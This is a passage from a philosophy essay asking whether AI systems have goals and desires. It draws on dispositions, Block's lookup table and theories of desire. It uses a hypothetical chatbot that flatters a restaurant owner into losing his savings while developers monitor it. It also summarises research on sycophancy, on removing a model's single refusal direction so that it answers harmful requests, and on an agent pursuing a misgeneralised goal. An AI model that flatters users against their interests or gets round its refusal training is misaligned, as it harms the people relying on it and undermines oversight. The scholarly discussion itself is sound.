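A skeptic could reply that a new context is just another input. Telling a model that it is writing for Reddit adds a few words to the prompt, and its answer is one more sample of the same policy. Santos-Grueiro's theorem still applies however many contexts researchers try, so another policy could match all their results and differ in contexts they haven't tried. Friedman and Duede accept much of this, writing that behavior in one context need not carry over to another.

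Varied tests can't prove how a model will behave in every case, as the skeptic says, but some tests are far more informative than others. Langosco and colleagues learned a great deal about their agent's goal by moving the coin, and would have learned almost nothing from another 10,000 levels with the coin on the right. Friedman and Duede therefore call for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. But people can design such tests only against alternatives they have thought of, and no amount of behavior can distinguish between explanations that fit the entire policy, as in the case of the man and his umbrella.

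So Friedman and Duede make a good case that researchers need behavior to interpret what they find inside a network, but not that behavior is enough. Researchers can also use what they find inside to decide which behavior to look for. If an engineer found activity in chatbot B that rose whenever a user seemed pleased, she would not yet know that B wanted approval, but she would have a reason to ask it about the restaurant.

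## Fragile glass, a giant lookup table and network weights: what underlies a disposition

An engineer who found activity in chatbot B that rose whenever a user seemed pleased might have found what underlies a disposition to flatter. Philosophers have long disagreed about how a disposition is related to whatever underlies it, mostly using glass as their example. On the simplest account, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. This account doesn't mention the structure of the glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle, Nelson Goodman and Quine endorsed this kind of analysis. C. B. Martin argued against it in 1994 with his example of a wire that goes dead just before anything touches it, and other philosophers soon found more counterexamples.

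### The sorcerer and the styrofoam dish

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis replaced Martin's device with a sorcerer. The sorcerer is fond of one glass, an exact duplicate of the other fragile glasses from the same production line. He does nothing to it, but if anything struck it, he would instantly cast a spell to toughen it, and it would not break. Lewis held that two things with the same inner structure, under the same laws of nature, must have the same dispositions. The other glasses are fragile, so this one is too, and the simple analysis is wrong about it.

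Philosophers call such an interfering factor a fink. It removes a disposition just when the disposition would have shown itself. Lewis pointed out that Martin's device could be an ordinary circuit breaker, as long as it cuts the current before anyone is electrocuted.

The sorcerer could also do the opposite. Suppose he would make a tough cup brittle if anything struck it. The cup would break if struck, but until then it isn't fragile. Lewis called this a finkish lack of a disposition.

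In other cases, the thing itself never changes. Packing material around a glass stops a blow from breaking it, but the glass is as fragile as before. Philosophers call this a mask. A mimic produces the result expected from a disposition in something that lacks that disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam comes running and tears the dish apart.

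| Case | Would it break if struck? | Is it fragile? |
|---|---|---|
| Glass that the sorcerer would toughen (fink) | No | Yes |
| Tough cup that he would make brittle (finkish lack) | Yes | No |
| Glass in packing material (mask) | No | Yes |
| Styrofoam dish near the man who hates it (mimic) | Yes | No |

Lewis's repair brings in the structure of the glass. Somewhat simplified, it runs:

*x* is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* has an intrinsic property B such that, if *x* underwent *s* and kept B for long enough, *s* and B would together cause *x* to give *r*.

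An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. B is the disposition's causal basis, which many philosophers call its categorical basis. For the glass, B might be the way its molecules are bonded. If the sorcerer's glass kept those bonds when struck, it would break, so it counts as fragile. Lewis added that B must include everything about *x* that helps cause the response. Otherwise, a cup with half of what it takes to break would count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half.

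The repair doesn't help with the packed glass, which would keep its bonds when struck and still not break. Lewis thought this only required describing the stimulus properly. A poison is a substance that kills if someone swallows it *without the antidote*, and perhaps a fragile thing is one that breaks if struck without packing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fits badly with his treatment of the sorcerer. If the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, as his answer allows, it lacks a disposition that an unpacked duplicate has, though he had insisted that duplicates have the same dispositions.

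### A chatbot that somebody is watching

Suppose developers read all of chatbot B's conversations every night and would retrain it as soon as they saw it flatter anyone. This doesn't make B's disposition to give a single flattering reply finkish, because the reply would come before the retraining. But B might need six months of weekly conversations to encourage the restaurant owner until his savings were gone, and the developers would retrain it after the first. Lewis described dispositions like this that take time to manifest, as when tiny cracks build up in a glass. If something would interrupt the process, the disposition to complete it is finkish, though the disposition to *begin* it is not.

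If B never ruins anybody in those six months, the developers deserve the credit. Lewis made a similar point about a man called Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but his brother is the dangerous one. A copy of B's weights on a computer that nobody monitors would have the same disposition, but no developers would be there to stop it from ruining people.

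A mask for a chatbot could be a separate program that blocks harmful replies after the chatbot has written them. Like packing material, it leaves the network unchanged. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, is harder to classify because it changes the weights but may leave the underlying tendency to answer such requests largely in place. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and found in each a single pattern of internal activity tied to refusing. When they removed the pattern, the models answered many harmful requests they would normally have declined.

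Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can interfere with one of the object's own dispositions. Sungho Choi imagined an object with the molecular structure of fragile glass and another built-in property that would destroy this structure if anything struck the object. He denied that it was fragile. Lewis thought such an object could have two opposite dispositions, one to break and one not to. Choi and Lewis would expect the same behavior from the object, and the same replies from a model that refuses requests. Lewis's description is more useful to a developer because it includes both properties. If further training weakened only the refusals, the model's old tendency to comply would show again.

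A model playing a role is the counterpart of a mimic. If a user asks for a scene with a ruthless swindler, the model may write the swindler's lies without being disposed to deceive the user. Lewis suggested that "fragile" refers to breaking by a direct and standard process, which doesn't include a man tearing up dishes. But he noted that other words have no such restriction. For example, HIV kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defenses against other infections, and people still call it a lethal virus.

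Whether the model *wants* to deceive anyone may depend on what produces its lies, just as whether a glass is fragile depends on what makes it break. The question of whether the model is dangerous is more like the one about the virus, because a convincing fraudulent letter can cost the restaurant owner his savings even if the model wrote it for a character in a play.

### Does "fragile" name a structure?

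Lewis's analysis says what it takes to be fragile, but he deliberately left open what fragility *is*. Three main answers were available to him.

Ryle held that to call a glass brittle is only to say what it would do. Peter Geach objected in 1957 that a physicist would lose patience with anyone who talked about magnets this way and saw no need to look for a difference between magnetized and unmagnetized iron beyond what would happen to them. Place answers that Ryle was explaining what the word "brittle" means, not offering a substitute for physics. Geach also likened Ryle to the doctor in Molière's play who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". Place replies that Ryle was explaining why one particular piece of glass broke, whereas the doctor was trying to explain why opium puts people to sleep in general. A dormitive power is a good explanation of why one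 patient fell asleep after taking opium, but it does not explain why opium has this effect in general, which requires chemistry.

The same goes for "B praised his business plan because it wants approval". This may explain one reply by connecting it to B's other behavior, but it doesn't explain why B generally behaves that way. Place also reports testimony that Ryle accepted the stronger claim that some mental dispositions may have nothing underlying them. That claim isn't plausible for a chatbot, because its replies come from weights that its developers can copy onto a disk.

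David Armstrong thought that a disposition is identical to its underlying basis. The fragility of a pane of glass is its molecular structure, and a desire is a state of the brain that is apt to cause certain behavior. Scientists have to discover which state this is, as they discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge. This view makes it easy to see how a desire can be a cause. Its disadvantage is that fragility is then one property in a wine glass and another in a biscuit.

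Prior, Pargetter and Jackson defended a third view in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982). Their first thesis is that every disposition has a causal basis. In a world where earlier events determine later ones, they argued, a fragile object that breaks when knocked must have had some property that, together with the knock, was enough to break it. Their second thesis is that the disposition is distinct from its basis. Some objects are fragile because of irregularities in their atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules, and fragility can't be identical to two different things. Their third thesis is that dispositions cause nothing, because the basis and the knock are already enough to cause the breaking.

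Lewis leaned toward their view but rejected the third thesis. He suggested that when a glass breaks, its having weak bonds and its having some basis for fragility are one and the same event, so both can count as the cause. (Place took yet another position, that the structure causes the disposition, as the construction of an engine gives it its horsepower.)

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's view would suit Belrose and Pope, who deny that an AI's goal explains its behavior. Belrose and Pope could accept that some structure in B's weights makes it flatter people, but deny that this structure is the goal. Armstrong would say that it *is* the goal. An engineer could do the same things about the flattery on either view, because all three parties expect B to behave differently if she changes the right structure.

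But the argument about atoms and molecules matters in practice. Two chatbots might share a disposition to flatter but have quite different structures underlying it, perhaps because their developers trained them separately. A tool that detects the structure in one might miss the different structure in the other.

### A nut or a center of gravity

A network's weights, together with the fixed program that runs them, underlie everything the network is disposed to do. They underlie B's flattery, spelling and knowledge of French. So it is true that B's goal is "in the weights", but this is equally true of every other goal and habit B has.

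Lewis ran into a related problem with glass. He considered calling a glass fragile if it would break when struck while its whole inner character stayed the same. But a glass that stayed the same inside could not be squeezed or start to vibrate, so it would not break. To explain the break, we have to identify the particular property that contributes to it.

For a goal, that would mean finding a part of the network, or a pattern in its activity, that one could change to alter how the network pursues that goal in many situations while leaving most of its other abilities alone. There may be no such part. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, contrasts Fodor's view of beliefs with Dennett's. On Fodor's view, someone with a good enough scanner could point to one part of a man's brain and truthfully say, "That's his belief that snow is white." Dennett compared beliefs and desires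 to centers of gravity. A chair really has a center of gravity, and engineers can use it to predict when the chair will tip over, but it isn't a piece of the chair that anyone could remove. Klempner sides with Dennett, though she thinks beliefs and desires do cause actions.

Researchers can study this question much more easily in neural networks than in brains, because they can change any number in a network and run it again. Just reading the numbers isn't enough to show whether they affect behavior. Xu and Rivera, for instance, fine-tuned some copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on their errors at every token of a text, and others on their errors at just one random token. A classifier could largely identify from a copy's internal activity which kind of training it had been through, even when the copies had trained on a different set of mathematics problems. The training had therefore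 left a trace, but the researchers didn't edit the activity, so they couldn't tell whether the trace affected what the models did.

### Editing the cheese

A 2023 experiment did involve such edits. Langosco and colleagues had trained networks to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one trained with the cheese always in a small area at the top right. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

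The network processes a picture of the maze in layers. Each layer produces many grids of numbers, called channels, whose positions roughly correspond to places in the maze. About halfway through the network, the researchers found eleven channels whose numbers tended to be high where the cheese was. When they set one number in one of these channels to a high value at a place without cheese, the mouse often went there, although they had changed neither the maze nor the weights. In another test, they measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted this difference from the activity while the mouse was moving. The mouse then mostly behaved as if the cheese weren't there.

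These channels are part of the basis of the mouse's disposition to go to cheese. The eleven channels do overlapping work, and editing them gave the researchers only partial control, so they aren't much like a nut. They also don't account for everything the mouse seemed to aim at, since it tended to head for the corner too. But the edits worked far too well for the channels to be like a chair's center of gravity, which can be moved only by moving part of the chair.

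It is less clear that the researchers had edited a *goal*. The channels tracked where the cheese was, so changing them may have given the mouse a false belief about the cheese's location and left its goal the same. Moving a road sign can likewise send a driver to the wrong town without changing where he wants to go. The same problem arose with the man and his umbrella. To separate the desire for cheese from the belief about its location, the researchers would have needed an edit that left the belief unchanged but made the mouse avoid the cheese or look for something else.

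Steven Byrnes expects such an edit to be possible in AI systems that learn a model of the world, use it to plan, and have a separate part that scores how desirable each plan is. Designers would build in the scoring part, and a simple process would adjust the scores whenever the reward was higher or lower than expected. Byrnes says explicitly that the desires in such a system are parts of its machinery, and that he doesn't mean it merely acts as if it had them. An engineer could then look for beliefs in the world model and for desires in the scores.

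This is a reasonable way to talk about a system built like that. Its scoring part differs from the goal slot that Belrose and Pope thought training was unlikely to produce, because designers would put it there themselves. Byrnes still expects the scores to become very complicated, since they would refer to items in the world model that nobody had labeled. He also expects them to be inconsistent, so the same plan might score well or badly depending on how the system considered it. Chatbots have no part that their designers set aside for scoring plans, so researchers have to find out whether training has produced anything similar.

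### Turning flattery up and down

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, comes closer to chatbot B. They studied several traits, including sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They instructed a language model to be sycophantic, asked it a series of questions and recorded its internal activity. They repeated this with instructions to avoid sycophancy, then subtracted the average activity in the second case from the average in the first. They call the resulting list of numbers a persona vector. Adding it to the model's activity made the replies more sycophantic, and subtracting it made them less so. They tested this on two models with seven or eight billion weights, and found that strong edits could also make a model worse at other things.

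The researchers have some evidence that the vector underlies more than *playing* a flatterer, even though it came from a model that had been told to flatter. When they fine-tuned models on data that made them more sycophantic, without any instruction to play a part, the models' activity shifted along the same vector. But sycophantic speech doesn't necessarily reflect a goal of winning approval. A model with that goal would flatter users who like flattery and be blunt with users who admire bluntness, and a vector that adds praise to every reply would not underlie that behavior.

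Finding one such vector also doesn't show that nothing else in the network has the same effect. To show that, researchers would need a nearly complete account of how the network works, which has proved very difficult to produce for large language models. An engineer can therefore hope to find and weaken one basis for B's flattery, but she can't yet be sure there are no others.

### Aunt Bertha's replies

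So far it has mattered how a network produces its replies, because an engineer might want to change them. Suppose nobody will ever change them, and another machine gives exactly the same replies by a completely different method. Block described a machine like this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he argued against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

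Block spoke of a capacity for intelligent behavior because an intelligent person who plays dumb still has that capacity. This view therefore has no counterexample like Putnam's super-Spartans, who feel pain but never show it. Block's machine is meant to be the opposite kind of pretender, with all the behavior and none of the intelligence. Such a pretender is hard to imagine, since pretending to be clever for an hour without a slip seems to require being clever.

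Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Block imagined a large team of programmers who list every one in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep those contributions consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine will respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

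He compared the machine to a man named Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other. His play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence that he can play chess, because every good move came from a grandmaster.

An obvious objection is that the machine could not exist. To show how large it would be, Block supposed, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. If an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He also described a smaller version that stores one reply for each possible sequence of remarks by the judge. If the judge speaks 50 times, it needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, replies, which is still far more than the number of particles in the universe.

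Block answered that the table's size doesn't matter if the claim is about what intelligence *is*. A definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if nobody had ever made a paper clip. This is a good answer to anyone who offers a definition, but size matters to someone who wants to know what a real chatbot is like. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens. The network can't store a separate reply for each prompt, so it must use the same machinery for enormous numbers of them.

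One could build this into the definition by requiring an intelligent system to respond sensibly without needing resources that grow explosively with the length of the conversation. Block welcomed this amendment as a concession to his view that intelligence depends partly on how a system works inside.

Another reply is that the table doesn't match a person's counterfactual behavior. The table lists every branch, so it matches what she would have said if the judge had asked something else, but it doesn't cover conversations longer than the programmers planned for. Block pointed out that people can't talk forever either, and that the programmers could plan for a whole human lifetime. Someone might insist that a person *could* go on forever if she had unlimited memory and never got bored. But this describes her in terms of memory, motives and the ability to use language, which a behaviorist isn't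 supposed to need.

Block's argument rules out some ways of producing behavior but leaves many others, so intelligent beings needn't all work in the same way. He thought that if friendly Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be crude prejudice to call them unintelligent just because their brains process information differently from ours.

### A table that flatters

Now suppose that the table contains chatbot B's replies instead of Aunt Bertha's, along with their probabilities if B could reply in more than one way. If the table would give the restaurant owner the same replies as B, with the same probabilities, does the table want his approval?

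By Dennett's 1981 criterion, the table has the goal of winning approval if B does, because the intentional stance predicts both equally well. A logical behaviorist would have to agree. Fodor would look for a state that represents approval and helps to cause the replies, and would find only a list. Jones's chess similarly suggests that the table's flattery is only a copy of B's. But Block's example is more convincing about intelligence than about goals. It seems absurd to call the table clever, but Chalmers is willing to say that even a thermostat has a goal in a sense that requires no mind, and perhaps the table has one in that sense too.

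On Lewis's analysis, each of the table's flattering replies has a basis, the entry that contains it. But no single property of the table underlies them all the way weak bonds underlie a glass's tendency to break when dropped, knocked or twisted. Chen and colleagues could make a model less sycophantic across many questions by subtracting a single vector. Making the table less sycophantic would require rewriting its entries one at a time. If having a goal requires a common basis for the various things one does to pursue it, then B might have a goal but the table would not.

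The restaurant owner would lose his savings on the advice of either machine, so the difference could matter to him only if somebody changed them. Suppose developers corrected every flattering reply in their 10,000 recorded conversations. The table would still flatter him, because they hadn't changed the entry for his question. Training B on the same corrections would also affect its replies to questions that weren't on record, including his, though not necessarily as the developers intended.

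## A chatbot, a game-playing agent and a language agent under three theories of desire

The lookup table and chatbot B would give the restaurant owner the same flattering advice. Whether either machine *wants* his approval depends on what a desire is. Some writers on AI risk set that question aside. In "Resources for Chapter 3", from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it did, reliably steering events toward certain outcomes. Most philosophers who defend a theory of desire consider action central to desire, but others think a desire also requires a feeling or a certain way of learning. If the latter are right, an engineer who studied only B's replies might miss what makes it want approval.

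### Three machines

A plain chatbot, such as B, answers each prompt using its weights and the text of the current conversation. It keeps no memory from one conversation to the next.

DQN is a network that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how it works. The network takes in the pixels on the screen and produces a number Q(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* that it could take in situation *s*. This number estimates how many points will follow in the long run, and DQN picks the action with the highest one. During training, a program checks each estimate against what happened next:

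error = R + γ · Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*).

R is the number of points the agent has just scored. Q(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount that makes later points count for less. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Suppose a game has a door worth 100 points, and the agent needs a key to open it. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment removes half the error. The first time the agent opens the door, the error is 100, so the estimate for opening it rises to 50. The next time the agent picks up the key, it scores nothing, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0 = 45, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 22.5. The agent has begun to value the key for what it leads to. Butlin thinks learning in this way makes DQN an agent. He contrasts it with AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, because AlexNet's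 label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that gives it a memory and lets it act. The usual example is Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters. Each character has a file of English sentences about its life, its goals and what it has seen. The program uses a language model to pick out the important memories, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day, which the model can revise as things happen. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe one character that started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into the plan.

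### The nervous tennis player

The most widely held theory ties desire to action. In the version that Michael Smith defends, to desire *p* is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about *p*. The word "believes" reintroduces the circularity from the case of the man and his umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that the definition needs this word because, without it, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter.

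The theory's great strength is that it explains why one desire can lead to many different actions. If Janet wants a mango, she may look in the fridge, go to the store or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. She can also want one but be too lazy to get up.

Dennis Stampe objected with the case of a tennis player who believes that he will double-fault if he serves a certain way. The thought makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will bring about a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau can answer that a desire is a state whose function is to produce the action, and producing double faults is not the function of the player's belief. Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees that is off, is harder to dismiss this way. He doesn't do it to hear anything, gets no pleasure from it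 and sees no point in it. Many philosophers deny that he wants the radios on.

The party planner in Smallville easily meets Smith's definition. Chatbot B meets it only if its replies are flexible. If B adds praise to everything it writes, it is like the woman who stutters. If it instead flatters people who like flattery and is blunt with people who admire bluntness, it does what it takes to be likely to win approval, at least on a thin reading of "takes".

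DQN is a borderline case because it has no belief that the key opens the door and only assigns a high value to picking up the key. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that some action-based theories would credit even a simple learner with beliefs if it responds to changes around it in ways that promote its goals. Butlin (2023) suggests in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that a system can act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to look ahead, which DQN doesn't do.

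### Creatures that can only watch the weather

Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that live rooted to the ground and care intensely about the local weather. They can't act and have no dispositions to act. They seem to want sunshine, since it delights them and rain upsets them, but Smith's definition implies that they want nothing.

Cases like this support a hedonic theory, on which to desire *p* is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that *p* and displeasure in its seeming that not-*p*. Carolyn Morillo reached a similar view from neuroscience. She identified pleasure with the brain's reward system releasing dopamine. Because this release, together with belief, also causes action, she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure.

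Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, changes Strawson's definition to handle the case of Charlotte, who would like to see an obscure sport again but finds the idea appealing only while she is unsure whether she ever will. If she came to believe that she would see it, she would immediately lose interest, much as the sorcerer's glass would lose its fragility if anything struck it. Smithies proposes that to desire *p* is to be disposed to feel pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines that *p*. Charlotte can imagine the game without believing that she will see it. The proposal also explains how people know what they want. Someone can find out whether she wants another glass of wine by imagining it and noticing how she feels, but she would have to ask her friend whether he wants one.

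The main difficulty is that people and animals will work hard for things they don't enjoy. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan describes a 1991 study in which hospitalized heroin addicts could earn a dose of morphine by pressing a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes. They did so for as little as 3.75 milligrams, a dose they had rated as worthless, but they didn't do so for salt water. Kent Berridge found that rats with raised dopamine run faster toward sugary food but don't lick their lips any more than usual when they eat it. Rats with very little dopamine may starve unless somebody feeds them, yet they show the normal signs of pleasure when fed.

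Smithies replies that Berridge's rats are like Radioman, because something moves them toward food they don't desire. He says much the same about a man who does his duty but takes no pleasure in the thought of it. This is consistent, but it makes desire a poor guide to behavior. To predict which rat would reach the food first, we would have to measure each rat's dopamine and ignore what Smithies calls its desires.

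On the hedonic theory, none of the three machines has desires unless it can feel pleasure, and nobody has shown that any of them can. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that many philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, so that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it. If so, a slightly modified language agent might have pleasures. But someone who holds the hedonic theory can't use that argument, because the theory already explains desire in terms of pleasure and the explanation would be circular.

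Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue in the other direction. They think people can want things without pleasure, as with Josh, who wants to run another 50-kilometer race but takes no pleasure in seeming to have run it. But if desire does require pleasure, they are ready to conclude that chatbots feel pleasure, because they are already convinced that chatbots have desires. The reasoning is valid but will persuade only people who share that conviction.

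### Frog legs and a candy bar

Wanting tea makes people put the kettle on, enjoy the thought of tea and keep thinking about it. Timothy Schroeder argues that in humans a single structure, the dopamine system, causes all these effects, and that a desire is this common cause. On his reading of the neuroscience, the system's job is a kind of unconscious learning, so he holds that to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning. "Reward" here means anything that triggers the learning, whether or not it is pleasant. His theory develops Fred Dretske's suggestion that a creature's desires determine which outcomes drive such learning.

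This theory can explain why Radioman doesn't seem to have a desire, since he has only a tendency to act. But it implies that something unable to move or feel could have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is likely to seem outlandish, and that nobody first learns what a desire is by hearing about reward-based learning.

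*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) finds a different fault in Schroeder's theory. In one example, Marge has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the idea, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. In another, Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it much too sweet. Since the frog legs produced a positive learning signal and the candy bar a negative one, Schroeder's theory seems to imply that Marge had wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want his Milky Way. A defender can say that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober thinks it is more natural to say that Homer wanted the candy bar and that Marge came to want frog legs only after trying them.

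On his revised theory, to desire *p* is to expect, through the reward system, that *p* will be rewarding. He supports this with an experiment on monkeys that could earn apple juice by pressing the correct lever when a light came on. At first their dopamine neurons responded to the juice, but after practice they responded to the light instead. A desire has to come before the action it causes, and only the prediction of reward comes early enough.

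### Does the network represent its reward?

DQN's training rule contains both a reward, R, and a prediction of reward, Q, which seems to fit these theories, but R never enters the network. The training program calculates R after the network has chosen an action, and uses it to change the weights. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that in this kind of training, the reward makes no difference to how the network processes the input that led to it. If "the system" includes the training program, something in it keeps track of points, but if it means only the network, Schroeder's definition may not apply even during training.

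The predictions are inside the network, but they are about actions. A value of 22.5 for picking up the key doesn't specify whether the expected benefit is an open door, a higher score or a pleasant sound.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares training to a demon who edits an agent's desires whenever they disagree with the reward. The demon doesn't know what the desires mean, so it adjusts whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. An agent trained this way could easily end up wanting something other than what earned the reward.

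The coin agent shows how far these things can come apart, since it ran past both the coins that its training rewarded and the spot by the wall where its critic predicted the most reward. (The predictions are a better guide to DQN, which uses them to choose its moves.)

Fine-tuning rewarded chatbot B for high ratings, but the ratings came only after its replies. B may have learned to represent how much a rater would approve of a reply, or it may only have picked up habits that raters like, such as agreeing politely.

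### When learning stops

Engineers often fix a system's weights once it plays well enough, so that it stops learning. If they did this to DQN between two games, it would make the same moves as before, but on Schroeder's definition it would seem to have lost all its desires, because nothing would drive its learning any more. This is hard to believe. If a drug kept Homer from learning anything for an afternoon, he would presumably still have desires.

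Schroeder could reply that people keep their desires while they sleep. On his theory, to have a lasting desire for *p* is to be organized so that a representation of *p* would help to produce a learning signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb connected to a switch that nobody has pressed. Homer may still be organized this way while the drug is working. For DQN, the answer depends on whether the training program, which is still on a disk somewhere, counts as part of DQN. Pober's own theory gives a mixed answer too. The frozen network still predicts reward, but he identifies a lasting desire with a readiness to produce learning signals when signs of the reward appear, and the frozen network produces none.

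Butlin takes a different approach to a related question. He thinks a frozen system is still an agent because its outputs result from a process that included the right kind of learning. By the same reasoning, a network trained only to copy DQN's moves would not be an agent, however well it copied them. Butlin accepts that even a perfect replica of a person that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first.

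A system's history can be useful evidence. A copycat network might play badly in situations its training examples didn't cover, where DQN would do better. But two networks with identical weights will make the same moves whatever their histories.

Cappelen and Dever also rely on history, arguing that training keeps the weights that score well, much as natural selection kept hearts that pumped blood, and that a chatbot can acquire aims in this way. They think ChatGPT aims at truth. But B's training mostly rewarded telling the truth, being helpful and pleasing the raters together, so we can't tell from its history which of these it aims at.

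A system with fixed weights can still learn in some ways. Butlin mentions networks that can connect rewards with the observations and actions that came before them, and then act differently, within a single stretch of input. A language agent can also write down what it has learned while the language model inside it stays the same. Reflexion, for example, evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones. It comes closer to meeting a reward-based definition than the party planner does, since the party planner's goal is just a sentence that somebody put in its file.

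| System | Action-based | Hedonic | Reward-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Yes, if it fits its replies to their likely effects | Only if it can feel pleasure | Doubtful, since it may not represent what training rewarded |
| DQN | In a thin sense | Only if it can feel pleasure | Arguable during training, doubtful once frozen |
| Smallville's party planner | Yes | Only if it can feel pleasure | Probably not, since its written goal drives no reward-based learning |

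### Does the party planner want a party?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have desires on almost every leading theory, including Fodor's, which requires inner states that represent things and cause behavior. The sentences in a Smallville character's file have meaning and help cause what the character does, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the character's language of thought is English.

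A sentence in the file may not have its ordinary effect, though. A programmer could make the software store the opposite of every goal and reverse it again when reading the file. "You desire that nobody comes to your party" would then lead the character to send out invitations. The language model may also have tendencies that the file doesn't mention. If the model were chatbot B, the character might plan whatever party its neighbors praised most.

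Butlin sets a stricter standard. In an abstract on PhilPeople, a website for philosophers, he writes that it isn't obvious that language agents are agents, because they choose what to do by consulting a language model. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides about the debate, summarizes his view that an agent must be able to change in response to information about its goals, so that it gets better at reaching them over several steps. On this view, a chatbot that has only learned to predict text is a borderline case. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning is enough to make a chatbot an agent, even though the training scores single replies and not whole conversations. The characters in Smallville also qualify, because they can learn from their memories.

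So both sides agree that the party planner is an agent. But Butlin denies that this gives it desires, since Radioman is an agent too and doesn't seem to want the radios on. He adds two conditions. First, the agent's choices must come from practical reasoning, a process whose function is to find actions that serve its goals. The model in Smallville learned to predict text, so it may only be writing what a party planner would plausibly do next. Second, the agent must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, as people do when they give up on something that keeps frustrating them. The characters in Smallville reflect on their memories, but their goals stay as the designers wrote them.

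Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini handle compulsions like Radioman's by borrowing Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the disposition comes from reasoning about how to reach one's basic goals. By this standard, the party planner may well be genuinely attracted to its party.

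Butlin's conditions describe ordinary human desires well, but some desires may not have to meet them. A man with a lifelong obsession that doesn't fit with anything else he cares about still seems to want what he is obsessed with. The conditions are still useful for predicting behavior. If the party planner is only imitating, it may do what planners do in stories even when this keeps guests away. If everyone in town refused the invitations, a human host would probably get discouraged, while a character whose goal is fixed in a file might keep inviting people indefinitely. A dispositionalist can accept these differences without adding to the theory, because they are differences in what the agent would do.

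Cappelen and Dever use Schroeder's list of typical features of desire, and a system needs only enough of them to count as having a desire. Besides action and pleasure, the list includes a tendency to believe that *p* is good and to attend to reasons for bringing it about. The party planner fits the list fairly well, since the Smallville software uses a character's goals to select which new observations deserve attention. DQN fits it much less well. The list is a sensible way to avoid arguing over one essential feature, but an engineer would still need to know which features a system had. A system that acts on a desire without attending to news about it will behave differently from one that attends to the news without acting.

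### What the extra element would predict

Smith's theory requires only beliefs and dispositions to act, and many philosophers take beliefs to be dispositions too. The hedonic theory adds a feeling, and David Lewis's example of a madman shows how little we may be able to infer about behavior from a feeling. The madman's pain feels as bad as anyone else's, but it makes him hold his hand over the flame. Smithies says the madman wants the pain to stop. If so, he does the opposite of what we would expect from someone with that desire.

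Most people pursue what gives them pleasure, so their feelings are good evidence of what they will do. Nobody has found such a link between pleasure and behavior in chatbots. If B enjoyed approval, that could matter a great deal to how people ought to treat it, but it wouldn't settle whether B would lie to the restaurant owner.

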